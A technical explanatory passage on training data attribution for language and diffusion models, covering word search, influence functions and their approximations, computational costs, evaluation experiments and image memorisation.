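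The sum runs over the words w of the query, which here is the model's output. In each term, f is the number of times w occurs in the document, and k and b are settings. The factor idf(w) is larger for rarer words, so "Lyon" counts for much more than "the". Each further occurrence of a word adds less to the score than the one before. With k = 1.2 and a document of average length, three occurrences count only 1.57 times as much as one.

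In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) presented a tool that searches for longer matches. It works with OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. OLMoTrace compares an output with all several trillion tokens of this data and returns verbatim matches within a few seconds.

The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the data, sorted by the text that starts there. A program can look up a phrase by halving the remaining range at each step, so searching four trillion positions takes only about 42 steps. OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of the output that occur word for word in the data, retrieves documents that contain them, and ranks these documents with BM25.

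Exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace, which relies on exact matching, on program code with renamed variables and functions. The tool did well on fragments of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed item. In fragments longer than 15 tokens, the new names broke the text into short matches that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

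A match between an output and the training data can't establish whether the response comes from memorised knowledge, creative combination or hallucination, although The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* reports that OLMoTrace lets users determine this. Thousands of documents may contain "The head office is in", and the model could have written the phrase without any particular one of them. A false statement can also occur word for word in the training data.

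The matching words may not be the important ones either. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B and found little verbatim overlap with the training data. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. The matches therefore provide almost no direct evidence about where the decisions came from. These shares don't prove that the model copied less often when it wrote the decision, because the decision is probably much shorter than the reasoning.

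This kind of search requires access to the training data. A web search may find the same sentence, but it won't show whether the model was trained on the page it appears on.

### Defining and estimating the leave-one-out effect

Let θ\* stand for the trained model's parameters (its learned numbers) and θ₋z for the parameters after retraining without document z. The leave-one-out effect of z on a query q is

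L(q, θ₋z) − L(q, θ\*)

where q is the text whose origin we want to explain and L is the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the text's probability. A positive effect means that removing z made the text less likely, so z had supported it. If the probability of "Lyon" falls from 0.40 to 0.38, for example, the loss rises by ln(0.40/0.38), or about 0.05.

Influence functions estimate this effect from the original model alone. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), the method comes from work in robust statistics published in 1974, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017.

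The derivation starts by changing the weight of one document slightly. Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over n documents. We add a term that changes the weight of z by ε:

θ(ε) minimises (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

With ε = 0, this gives the original model. With ε = −1/n, the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which has the same result as removing z. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

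(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

A small change in ε adds some of z's gradient to this equation. The parameters must then move just enough to bring the total back to zero. How far they move depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Differentiating the equation at ε = 0 gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ\*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

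Removing z means moving ε from 0 to −1/n. If the parameters keep changing at their initial rate, they shift by about

(1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

Multiplying this shift by the slope of the query's loss gives the influence function:

leave-one-out effect ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q, θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*)

One gradient gives the change in parameters that would make q more likely, and the other does the same for z. If the two changes are similar, z supports q. The inverse Hessian gives less weight to directions in which the training loss curves sharply, because moving the parameters in those directions would quickly raise the loss on the other documents.

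### An example with three numbers

We can check how good the estimate is on a model with a single parameter, θ. The training documents are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the loss for a number x is ½(θ − x)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, so θ\* = 3. The gradient for x is θ − x, and H = 1.

Removing 6 moves the mean to 1.5. The formula predicts a shift of (1/3)(3 − 6) = −1, which would put θ at 2. For a query at 2, the slope of the loss is 3 − 2 = 1, so the estimated change in loss is also −1. In fact, the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125, a change of only −0.375. The same calculation for each of the three numbers gives:

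| Number removed | New mean | True change in the query's loss | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +1.5 | +0.67 |
| 2 | 3.5 | +0.625 | +0.33 |
| 6 | 1.5 | −0.375 | −1 |

Two assumptions failed. The formula uses the curvature of the loss with all three numbers present, but removing 6 lowers the curvature to 2/3, so θ moves by 1.5 instead of 1. With n numbers, the true shift is n/(n − 1) times the predicted one, so this error is negligible when n is large.

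The formula also treats the query's loss as a straight line. Following the slope at θ = 3 down to θ = 2 would take the loss from 0.5 to −0.5, although the loss can't be negative. This error also shrinks with more data, because removing one number then moves θ less. With 100 copies of each number, removing one 6 changes the query's loss by −0.00998, and the formula gives −0.01000.

The table also shows that the most similar training example doesn't always have the largest effect. The number 2 is identical to the query, but removing 1 raises the query's loss more. The mean was higher than the query, and 1 lowered it more than 2 did.

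### Why neural networks are harder

In the example, θ\* is a true minimum and the loss curves upwards around it. Sindlinger and colleagues note that neural networks usually violate both conditions. Developers rarely train until the loss stops falling, and in some directions the loss is flat or curves downwards, so H may have no usable inverse. The standard remedy, damping, makes the calculation possible by adding a small positive number to the curvature in every direction. But Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work that found such fixes move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect.

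Removing any one of 500 pages that repeat the same fact may have almost no effect on the output, so the leave-one-out effect may be the wrong thing to measure. Shapley values would share the credit among the pages, but calculating them exactly requires retraining the model on every possible subset of the data, which means about 10³⁰ training runs for just 100 documents. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bergson*, which describes a software library for data attribution, that practical methods instead assume that the effect of removing a group of documents is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

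### Approximations for large models

Even a model the size of GPT-2 has about 10⁸ parameters, so its Hessian has about 10¹⁶ entries, far too many to compute and invert. Each document's gradient also has as many entries as the model has parameters, so storing the gradients of a million documents for a 7-billion-parameter model would take 14 petabytes at two bytes per entry.

Random projection, which Park and colleagues used in TRAK, reduces the storage. The program multiplies every gradient by the same random matrix to get a much shorter vector. Dot products between gradients stay roughly the same, so the program can compute one short vector per document and reuse it for every query. Some newer versions multiply each layer's gradient by a small random matrix on each side. With 64 dimensions per side, the gradient of a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix shrinks from nearly 17 million numbers to 4,096.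 The projection adds some random error to the scores.

The simplest option is to leave out the Hessian and compare the query's gradient directly with each document's gradient, a method called gradient similarity. It needs no pass over the data to estimate curvature, so it takes the least computation of these methods, but it doesn't account for how much changing the model's parameters would increase the loss on other documents. It is a shortened form of TracIn, a 2020 method that adds up such comparisons at several points during training.

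TrackStar, a method from 2025, estimates the curvature from the projected gradients. It multiplies each gradient's entries pairwise and averages the products over the training documents and the queries, which takes one pass over the training data. This average only roughly approximates the true curvature. TrackStar also gives less weight to the directions that dominate the queries' gradients, so that features common to all queries don't determine the ranking. It then scales every gradient to the same length. This keeps documents with unusually large gradients from always ranking first, but the scores no longer estimate how much the loss would change.

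K-FAC stays closer to the theory. It replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, a related measure of curvature that is never negative. It also treats each layer separately, so it misses interactions between layers, and assumes that a layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. With these simplifications, a 4,096 × 4,096 layer requires two matrices of 17 million entries each instead of one with 2.8 × 10¹⁴.

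EK-FAC makes another pass over the data to correct the estimated curvature in each direction that K-FAC identifies. The correction seems to matter little, since the rankings from the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.97 in a small comparison by Sindlinger and colleagues. In their original form, both methods require a lot of computation, mainly because they must recompute a full-sized gradient for every training document with each new batch of queries. Projecting the gradients avoids this repetition but makes the estimate less exact.

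### Following the training run

Apart from the full version of TracIn, all these methods use only the finished model. MAGIC, from 2025, follows the whole training run. It gives every training example a weight of 1 and applies the chain rule backwards through each update, from the query's loss to the start of training. This gives the rate at which the query's loss would change with each example's weight. MAGIC needs no inverse Hessian and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. It still uses a straight line to predict what happens when a weight falls from 1 to 0, and the result applies to a single run with its own random order of documents.

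To work backwards, the program needs the model's state at every update. Saving all the states would take too much disk space, so the program saves some and recomputes the rest. For a run of N updates, the original version's computation grows as N log N and its disk space grows as log N. Quirke and colleagues add a version whose computation grows only as N, but whose disk space grows as √N.

SOURCE, a method from 2024, divides the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each one. It needs only a few saved states, called checkpoints, but does not account for changes within a segment.

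Quirke and colleagues advise using the feasible method closest to MAGIC, and in their retraining test the methods that followed training more closely did better. But both MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints from the training run. The developers of Llama and Qwen have released only the final models, so outsiders can apply the two methods to these models only for fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) that they do themselves.

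### How much do the methods cost?

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, compared the costs on a small task. They fine-tuned three models on 512 passages of 128 tokens and then scored all the passages for 64 queries, using a single B200 graphics processor with 183 GB of memory. The table gives the time for Bergson's versions of the methods, not counting the fine-tuning:

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
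|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | 34 seconds | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| EK-FAC | 3 minutes | 76 minutes | Not enough GPU memory |
| SOURCE | 14 minutes | 7.8 hours | Not enough disk space |
| MAGIC | 21 minutes | Not enough GPU memory | Not enough GPU memory |

The software makes a large difference to running time. The researchers' own library, dattri-LLM, ran EK-FAC on the Qwen model in about 7 minutes and on the OLMo model in 57 minutes. Training fewer parameters also helps. Quirke and colleagues were able to apply MAGIC to a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 130 million tokens because they used LoRA, a technique that trains only small matrices added to the model and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

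Claims about scale can mislead if they mention only the size of the model. Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on models with up to 110 billion parameters, but they used only 512 passages of 512 tokens each, or about 260,000 tokens in all. For the largest model, K-FAC with projected gradients processed 5.9 passages per second on four H200 processors. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take about ten years. More processors would shorten this, and a long run would spread the fixed overhead over more text, but a word search of the same data takes seconds.

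For this reason, researchers often score only a sample of the training data. An influential document outside the sample can't appear in the results, however good the method is. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens but scored about 5 million sentences. They also mention earlier work that applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

### Training on the output instead

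Exchanging the output q and the training document z doesn't change the influence function's value. This suggests that we can also estimate influence by training the model briefly on the output and seeing which training documents this affects.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trace an output to training documents using two copies of the model. They train one copy for ten steps to make the output more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely. Each training document's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. If the output is "The head office is in Lyon", a news report gets a high score when its loss differs greatly between the copies.

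The method doesn't need a gradient for every document each time it explains an output, but it does have to run both copies over all the training data. The absolute value also hides whether a document made the output more or less likely. Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on models similar to GPT-2 that they had trained on at most 230 million tokens. They chose to explain whole generated texts, including their style, and such texts may have no single correct source document.

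### Choosing what to attribute

All of these methods require us to specify what we want to explain, usually the loss on a whole sentence. The gradient for "The head office is in Lyon" then depends on the grammar and the phrase "head office" as well as on the city, so a document may get a high score because the model learned the grammar or wording of such sentences from it. Using only the loss on the token "Lyon" reduces this problem.

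Comparing two sentences is more specific. If s is the sentence with "Lyon" and s′ is the same sentence with "Paris", the contrast for a document z is

influence of z on s − influence of z on s′

A document that only taught the model to write about head offices should affect the sentence with "Lyon" and the sentence with "Paris" about equally, so most of its influence cancels out. A document that makes "Lyon" more likely than "Paris" keeps a high score. But the contrast needs a suitable alternative, because a document that ruled out Lille may score close to zero in a comparison with Paris.

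*LLM Attributor* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that displays such comparisons. In its example, a developer fine-tunes LLaMA2-13B on articles about disasters, and the model sometimes gives "directed-energy weapons" instead of "dry weather" as the cause of the 2023 wildfires in Hawaii. The highest-scoring document for the false answer is a social media post that spreads this conspiracy theory. The developer removes the post, adds reliable articles and fine-tunes the model again, and the model then gives accurate answers. Because the developer made both changes at once, we can't tell whether removing the post would have been enough.

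A behaviour such as flattery can appear in thousands of different sentences, and the documents that influenced one of them may have little to do with flattery. Quirke and colleagues therefore generate several responses to a prompt and have another model score how strongly each one shows the behaviour. They then weight the responses' gradients by these scores, combine them, and trace the result to the training data.

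Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, trace a concept inside the model instead. They represent it as a direction v in the vectors of one layer, found for example with a sparse autoencoder, and measure how strongly it is active on a test text x:

f(x) = v · a(x)

where a(x) is the layer's vector. They then replace the gradient of the query's loss in the influence function with the gradient of f(x). The scores estimate which training documents made the model represent flattery more strongly, rather than which ones made a particular flattering sentence more likely. This can only work if the direction really corresponds to the concept.

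Kowal and colleagues also tried faster versions. The full method took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 training examples, while the simplest version, which only computes v · a(z) for each training document z, took 57 seconds. The simplest version measures whether a document expresses the concept, not whether training on it changed the model. A flattering document would score highly even if the model already wrote that way and training on the document barely changed it. Another version, which took 142 seconds, reduces this problem by subtracting the score of the model's own response to the same prompt.

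## Do the documents scored as influential carry what the model learned?

The documents that influence methods rank highest are usually related to the output, but many don't contain the fact or pattern that the model learned. In a controlled test of grammar on small models, 30% to 86% of the best influence method's top documents contained the relevant pattern, depending on which pattern was tested. Other methods scored as low as 12%. For facts, no influence method got above 35%. These figures don't directly measure how often the methods are wrong, because a document can affect an answer without stating it.

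### Filtering a pattern out of the training data

Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. One model in each pair learned from the full text, and the other learned from the same text without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. If only the first model passed a test, the researchers attributed its success to the removed sentences. They then counted how many of an influence method's ten highest-ranked sentences were among those removed.

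Each grammar test pairs a correct sentence with a nearly identical wrong one. The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The researchers ranked training sentences by the difference between their influence on the two versions. These are the results for the largest model:

| Correct and wrong sentence | Accuracy with and without the removed data | K-FAC, top-ten hits | TrackStar | Gradient similarity |
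|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98%, 91% | 86% | 78% | 77% |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86%, 54% | 51% | 45% | 35% |
| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 59%, 45% | 50% | 15% | 37% |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75%, 50% | 30% | 20% | 12% |

BM25, the word-search formula, scored 100% on reflexives such as "himself". The test was easy because the two test sentences differ only in the reflexive, so subtracting one BM25 score from the other favours sentences that contain "himself". The researchers had also found the reflexive sentences by searching for reflexives, so every sentence that contained one counted as a hit.

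The 30% for K-FAC probably understates how relevant the sentences it ranked highly were. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but a model could learn from it that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Most of the highly ranked sentences that lacked the full pattern contained partial evidence of this kind.

Other results suggest that the scores partly reflect shared words. In the largest model, 96% of K-FAC's hits for reflexives contained the same reflexive as the test sentence. For reflexives and questions, K-FAC found the target sentences only slightly more often when the model had learned the pattern from them than when it hadn't. This difference is smaller than we would expect if the scores measured only what the model had learned.

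Someone who wants to explain an ordinary output usually has no matching wrong sentence to compare it with. Ranking documents by the correct sentence alone worked about as well as using both for two of the patterns, but much worse for reflexives and words like "anymore".

### Facts without a single source

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues started with 7,731 relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They kept a fact only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different phrasings and the fact's two names occurred together in at least ten training sentences. This left 601 facts for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and 3,221 for a model trained on Wikipedia.

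At most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences named both entities in the Common Corpus model, and at most 26% did in the Wikipedia model, though both figures are far better than picking sentences at random. Of the sentences K-FAC selected for the Wikipedia model, 66% named only one of the two entities. An overlapping 22% were fragments without a proper verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these fragments to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a short text more weight.

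The filtering experiment suggests that a sentence that names only Paris can help a model learn that Paris is the capital of France. The researchers removed every sentence that named both entities of a fact the model had learned. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed sentences that named it alone. Yet accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% in the Common Corpus model and from 20.5% to 17.3% in the Wikipedia model. In a smaller model, trained on 1.3 billion tokens, accuracy fell by 9.1 points.

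The net change is small because gains partly offset losses. The full Wikipedia model had learned 659 of the facts. The filtered model got 398 of these (about 60%) right, even though the sentences that most directly supported them had been removed. It got the other 261 wrong, but it also got 158 facts right that the full model had got wrong.

The filter may have missed sentences that used unusual forms of a name. A model can also reach the right answer even if its training data doesn't state the fact. It may favour an answer that is common in that data, or generalise from related facts. If a person's name looks Polish, for example, "Warsaw" is a reasonable guess for the birthplace. Sentences about Warsaw, or about other people with similar names, would then have contributed to the answer. Such an answer has no single source, so a method that returns only sentences stating the fact would give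 an incomplete explanation.

This doesn't prove that the particular sentences K-FAC chose mattered. The researchers removed whole categories of sentences, not each method's top ten, so some of the single-name sentences may have had no effect.

### Do larger models give the same picture?

Earlier work on larger models also found that the documents scored as influential often differ from those that support a fact. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Grosse and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply influence functions to large language models. After reading highly ranked documents, they concluded that surface features affected the scores more than meaning did. Chang and colleagues (2025) found that TrackStar was worse than BM25 at retrieving training examples that state a fact. Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found supporting documents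 among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30–55% of cases.

These studies used different measures, so we can't compare their percentages directly. It is much easier to find support somewhere among 500 documents than to fill the top ten with it. But in all these studies, a document's influence score was an unreliable guide to whether it states the answer. BM25 is better at finding such statements because it searches for the names in them.

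Grosse and Ruis's results also suggest that in larger models, influential documents share more abstract features with the output. Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar pattern on a small scale with reflexives. As the training data grew, K-FAC returned fewer sentences with reflexives and more with related constructions. A falling hit rate could therefore mean that a model has learned a more general rule.

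### Repeated facts and misleading wording

In real training data, nobody knows exactly which documents taught a model a fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this problem by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented knowledge. The model learned functions that always return a fixed value in one task and rules for sorting objects into queues in another.

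The researchers taught a model 50 facts and varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, each worded differently. For a fact stated in N documents, they measured the share of those documents that a method ranked in its top N. With one document per function, TRAK scored about 0.9 and EK-FAC 0.70. With 50, TRAK's score fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's to 0.45. Adding distractors, which copied the wording of the test questions but described irrelevant functions, reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. No gradient-based method scored above 0.32 on the sorting rules. BM25 did well throughout, helped by the functions' unique names and the rules' distinctive words.

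Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to how the methods score individual tokens. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution. The usual loss makes this worse. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, then

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log(p/(1 − p)))

where the right-hand gradient uses the log-odds of the token instead of its log-probability. At p = 0.99, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The token that states a well-learned fact may therefore contribute less to the score than an unimportant word that the model finds hard to predict.

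The researchers tried using log-odds gradients and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens. In one test with 50 documents per function and distractors, comparing gradients by their dot product scored 0.01, no better than chance. Counting only the top ten tokens raised the score to 0.30, log-odds gradients alone to 0.35, and both together to a perfect 1.00. Across several methods and settings, combining them improved scores by 35 to 72 percentage points.

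These scores measure how well a method finds documents that state the fact. If 50 documents state it, a low score for one of them could correctly estimate the effect of leaving it out of training and still count as a failure. Yu and colleagues provide more direct evidence by using retraining as the test on another fact-tracing benchmark, FTRACE-TREX. Log-odds gradients improved the results of every method they tried, by a factor of up to 4.9.

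### Deleting, repeating and rewriting examples

If an influence score is right, changing the examples scored as influential should change the model in the predicted direction. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on the fine-tuning data of four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They wanted to explain abstention, which is when a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

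The researchers used EK-FAC and 300 questions of this kind to rank the training examples by their predicted effect. They called the top examples helpful and the bottom ones harmful. In groups that each made up 2.5% of the data, they deleted the examples, doubled their weight, or kept the instructions and rewrote the responses. After each change, they retrained the model with the data in the same order. They made the same changes to random examples for comparison.

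Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects on abstention, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights showed no consistent pattern either. Rewriting the examples' responses to abstain worked much better. After ordinary training, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model abstained on 47% of unanswerable questions. Rewriting random examples raised this to 50%, rewriting the helpful examples raised it to 60%, and rewriting the harmful ones raised it to 63%.

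The researchers repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. The OLMo2 model's safety score on HarmBench, a set of such requests, was 0.841 without any changes:

| Change to the selected examples | Helpful | Harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Responses rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Responses rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

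The method predicted that giving the harmful examples more weight would make the model less safe, but its safety score rose slightly. Giving the helpful examples more weight lowered the score. Deleting examples also failed to distinguish the two groups. Only rewriting the examples' responses to comply with the requests had a large effect. On HarmBench, rewriting the selected examples reduced safety more than rewriting random ones. On another set of harmful requests, rewriting random examples was almost as damaging as rewriting the helpful ones, with scores of 0.346 and 0.334 respectively.

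Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores identify examples with leverage over a behaviour, but that deleting or reweighting those examples fails to use that leverage. This finding is useful for someone who wants to change a model. Deletion is the more relevant test for explaining an existing model, because it shows whether the original example made a difference. Rewriting measures how much the model would learn from a different response to the same instruction. For example, a question about an unknowable future event is a good one for teaching a model to abstain, even if the original response had no effect.

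### Errors in methods that follow training

The predictions may fail because influence functions use only the finished model. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines methods that follow the training run instead. It checks them against the result of removing an example from one update and replaying the rest of the same run.

The researchers divide the errors into three kinds. The formula may not match the way training worked, it may use a straight line to approximate a curved response, or the hardware may give slightly different results when it repeats a calculation. Errors of the last kind were relatively small.

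The largest mismatch came from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Existing formulas assumed plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW. AdamW carries part of earlier gradients into later updates and adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. Removing an example therefore also changes how the model responds to later examples, in a way those formulas don't capture.

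Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW. For GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate they tested, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects rose from 0.48 to 0.84. For Llama 3.2-1B, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest rate but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. A higher learning rate makes each update larger, so a straight line approximates its effect less well. These errors accumulate over the remaining steps, which makes examples seen early in training harder to score than those seen near the end.

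### Do the methods agree with each other?

Agreement between attribution methods might seem like a substitute for retraining a model when retraining is impractical. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal vectors or attention patterns, a separate text-embedding model, or only shared words.

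Methods of the same type agreed moderately in how they ranked the training data, but methods of different types agreed little. The level of agreement between types varied by task, with a similar pattern across models. When different types did agree, it was partly because of shared words and features of the prompt format. Agreement for these reasons doesn't show that a document influenced the output.

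Earlier studies found that different types of methods often do about equally well in practical tasks. Schoenegger and Roth suggest this is because the methods agree on which of two documents matters more, even though their full rankings differ. They tested this by using one method's scores to predict which document in a random pair another method would score as more influential.

This explanation may add less than it seems to, because Kendall's rank correlation, one of the measures used to compare full rankings, is itself calculated from pairs. If two methods order 60% of pairs the same way, the correlation is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. A low correlation and better-than-chance agreement on pairs can therefore be the same result.

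### Another seed, another effect

Better approximations can reduce the errors that Deng and colleagues measured, but they measured those errors against a replay of a single training run. Training again with another seed changes the starting parameters or the order of the documents, and this may change the effect of removing a document. An estimate that is perfect for one run may therefore be wrong for another. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work from 2025 that found this leave-one-out effect highly sensitive to the randomness in training.

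We could define a document's effect as an average over many runs, but measuring it would take a lot of computation. Suppose the probability of "Lyon" has a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds, and removing one document lowers it by 0.001 on average. If the runs are independent, reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.0005 takes 20,000 runs with the document and 20,000 without it. An average also wouldn't explain why one particular model wrote "Lyon", since that model came from one run.

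The filtering experiment has this problem as well. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model once, and the two models in a pair read their data in different orders. Chance may therefore explain some of the 261 facts that disappeared from the Wikipedia model and some of the 158 new ones. With only 68 million training tokens, removing the reflexives even raised accuracy on them, from 58% to 62%.

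### When only the group matters

The second limit is that adding up documents' individual effects, the usual shortcut for estimating their combined effect, can give a badly wrong answer even if each individual effect is exact.

Suppose ten documents state that the company's head office is in Lyon, and the probability of "Lyon" after training on k of them is 1 − 0.9 · 0.5ᵏ. With all ten, the probability is 0.9991. Removing any one lowers it by 0.0009, so the ten individual effects add up to about 0.009. Removing all ten lowers the probability to 0.10, a fall of 0.90, which is about 100 times the sum of the individual effects.

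Adding the scores of individual documents can also overstate their combined effect. One document might state that a company shares a building with its parent firm, and another that the parent firm is in Lyon. If the model needs both to answer correctly that the company is in Lyon, removing either one destroys the whole effect. Each document's score then equals the whole effect, and the sum is twice the effect of removing both.

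Retraining without the whole group measures the joint effect directly, but someone has to choose the group first. Searching for the company's name would find the ten repeated statements but miss the document about the parent firm, unless that document also named the company.

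## Which training images did a generated image draw on?

Large diffusion models rarely reproduce a training image, and most known copies are of images that appeared many times in the training data. For other outputs, researchers can find groups of training images whose removal changes the picture, but their tests, which retrain the model without those images, have used only fairly small datasets.

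Suppose a model generates an image of a dog on a beach, and a photographer finds a similar photograph of hers in the training data. Anyone can see that the two pictures resemble each other. The model copied her photograph if it reproduced all or part of it almost exactly. The photograph influenced the generated image if the image would have been different without it. A photograph can influence an image without resembling it, for instance by helping the model learn what wet fur looks like. If the training data contains 100 copies of her photograph, any one copy might have almost no influence even if the model reproduced the photograph, as with repeated facts in text.

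### How often do models copy?

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) used a strict definition of copying in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They measured the distance between two images as the root mean squared difference between their pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted a training image as extracted if a generated image came within 0.15 of it. A recognisable new portrait of Barack Obama did not count, because even the nearest training images were more than 0.3 away.

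The researchers searched Stable Diffusion 1.4 for copies by generating 500 pictures from the caption of each of its 350,000 most duplicated training images. Different seeds normally give different pictures, so at least ten nearly identical ones suggested a memorised image. The search found 94 copies, about one for every 3,700 captions, and the researchers identified 13 more by eye. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, but the search covered only the most duplicated images.

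Google's Imagen reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images. We can't compare this rate directly with Stable Diffusion's, which was measured on its 350,000 most duplicated images, because the top 1,000 should be easier to extract. A test on images unlike the rest of the training data allows a better comparison. Imagen reproduced 3 of 500 such images, and Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Carlini and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger capacity, longer training and smaller dataset. Duplication makes copying much more likely, but it isn't necessary, since the three images Imagen reproduced in this test each occurred only once in its training data.

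Models trained on small datasets copy their training images more readily. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) summarises an experiment by the same researchers with 16 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. Among about 1.05 million generated images, they found copies of 1,280 different training images, or 2.6% of the dataset's 50,000.

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues also looked for partial copies, such as a background from a training image behind a new subject. They generated images with Stable Diffusion from 9,000 random training captions and compared them with 12 million of its more than 2 billion training images. About 170 outputs (1.9%) had a similarity score above 0.5 to a training image, and the researchers saw a lot of copying among these. This rate is higher than Carlini and colleagues'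 partly because the definition of copying is looser.

None of the outputs matched the image whose caption the researchers had used as the prompt, so comparing an output only with training images that have similar captions could miss copies. A stock phrase was sometimes enough to trigger a copy. For example, adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced one particular sofa about 20% of the time.

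These rates come from models released in 2022. There is less evidence on later commercial models. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) uses ten training images that Midjourney v6 appears to have memorised, but we can't use such a collection to estimate how often the model copies.

### Why don't models always copy?

A model that minimised its denoising loss perfectly on a finite set of images could only reproduce those images. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, set out the reason. Given a noisy image x, the best guess at the clean image is a weighted average of all the training images z, with weights proportional to

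exp(−‖x − √ᾱ z‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ)))

where ᾱ falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases and 1 − ᾱ is the variance of the noise. Suppose the squared distances for two training images are 10 and 12. With a noise variance of 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the variance were 0.1 and the distances the same, the nearer image would get 0.99995. As the noise disappears, the average thus settles on a single training image.

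Real networks don't reach this optimum when the dataset is large. Somepalli and colleagues trained models on photographs of celebrity faces. With 300 photographs, most outputs were extremely similar to a training image, and with 3,000, some were still blatant copies. With the full set of about 30,000, the outputs were on average no closer to the training images than the training images were to each other.

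*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains where new images come from. In a convolutional network, each pixel's prediction depends only on the patch around it, and the network treats a patch the same way wherever it occurs. Under these restrictions, the best guess for a pixel is a weighted average over patches from anywhere in any training image. Different parts of the picture can therefore end up matching patches from different training images, producing a mosaic that may not match any training image as a whole.

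After one setting that varies with the noise level was adjusted, the theory predicted the outputs of purely convolutional networks with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 on four datasets, where 1 would be perfect. For networks with attention, which connects distant parts of an image, the figure on CIFAR-10 was about 0.77. Current text-to-image models rely heavily on attention, so the theory probably describes them less well. If it holds even roughly, though, a generated dog and the beach behind it may come from different training images, and a single ranking for the whole picture would mix the sources of the two.

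### Why attribution is harder than for text

A language model gives the probability of a text in a single run. Computing the probability of an image takes many runs of a diffusion model, so most methods use the denoising loss instead. This loss is an average over noise levels and random noise, which methods can only estimate from a few samples. If a method uses different samples for a generated image and a training image, the difference it measures comes partly from the noise rather than the images.

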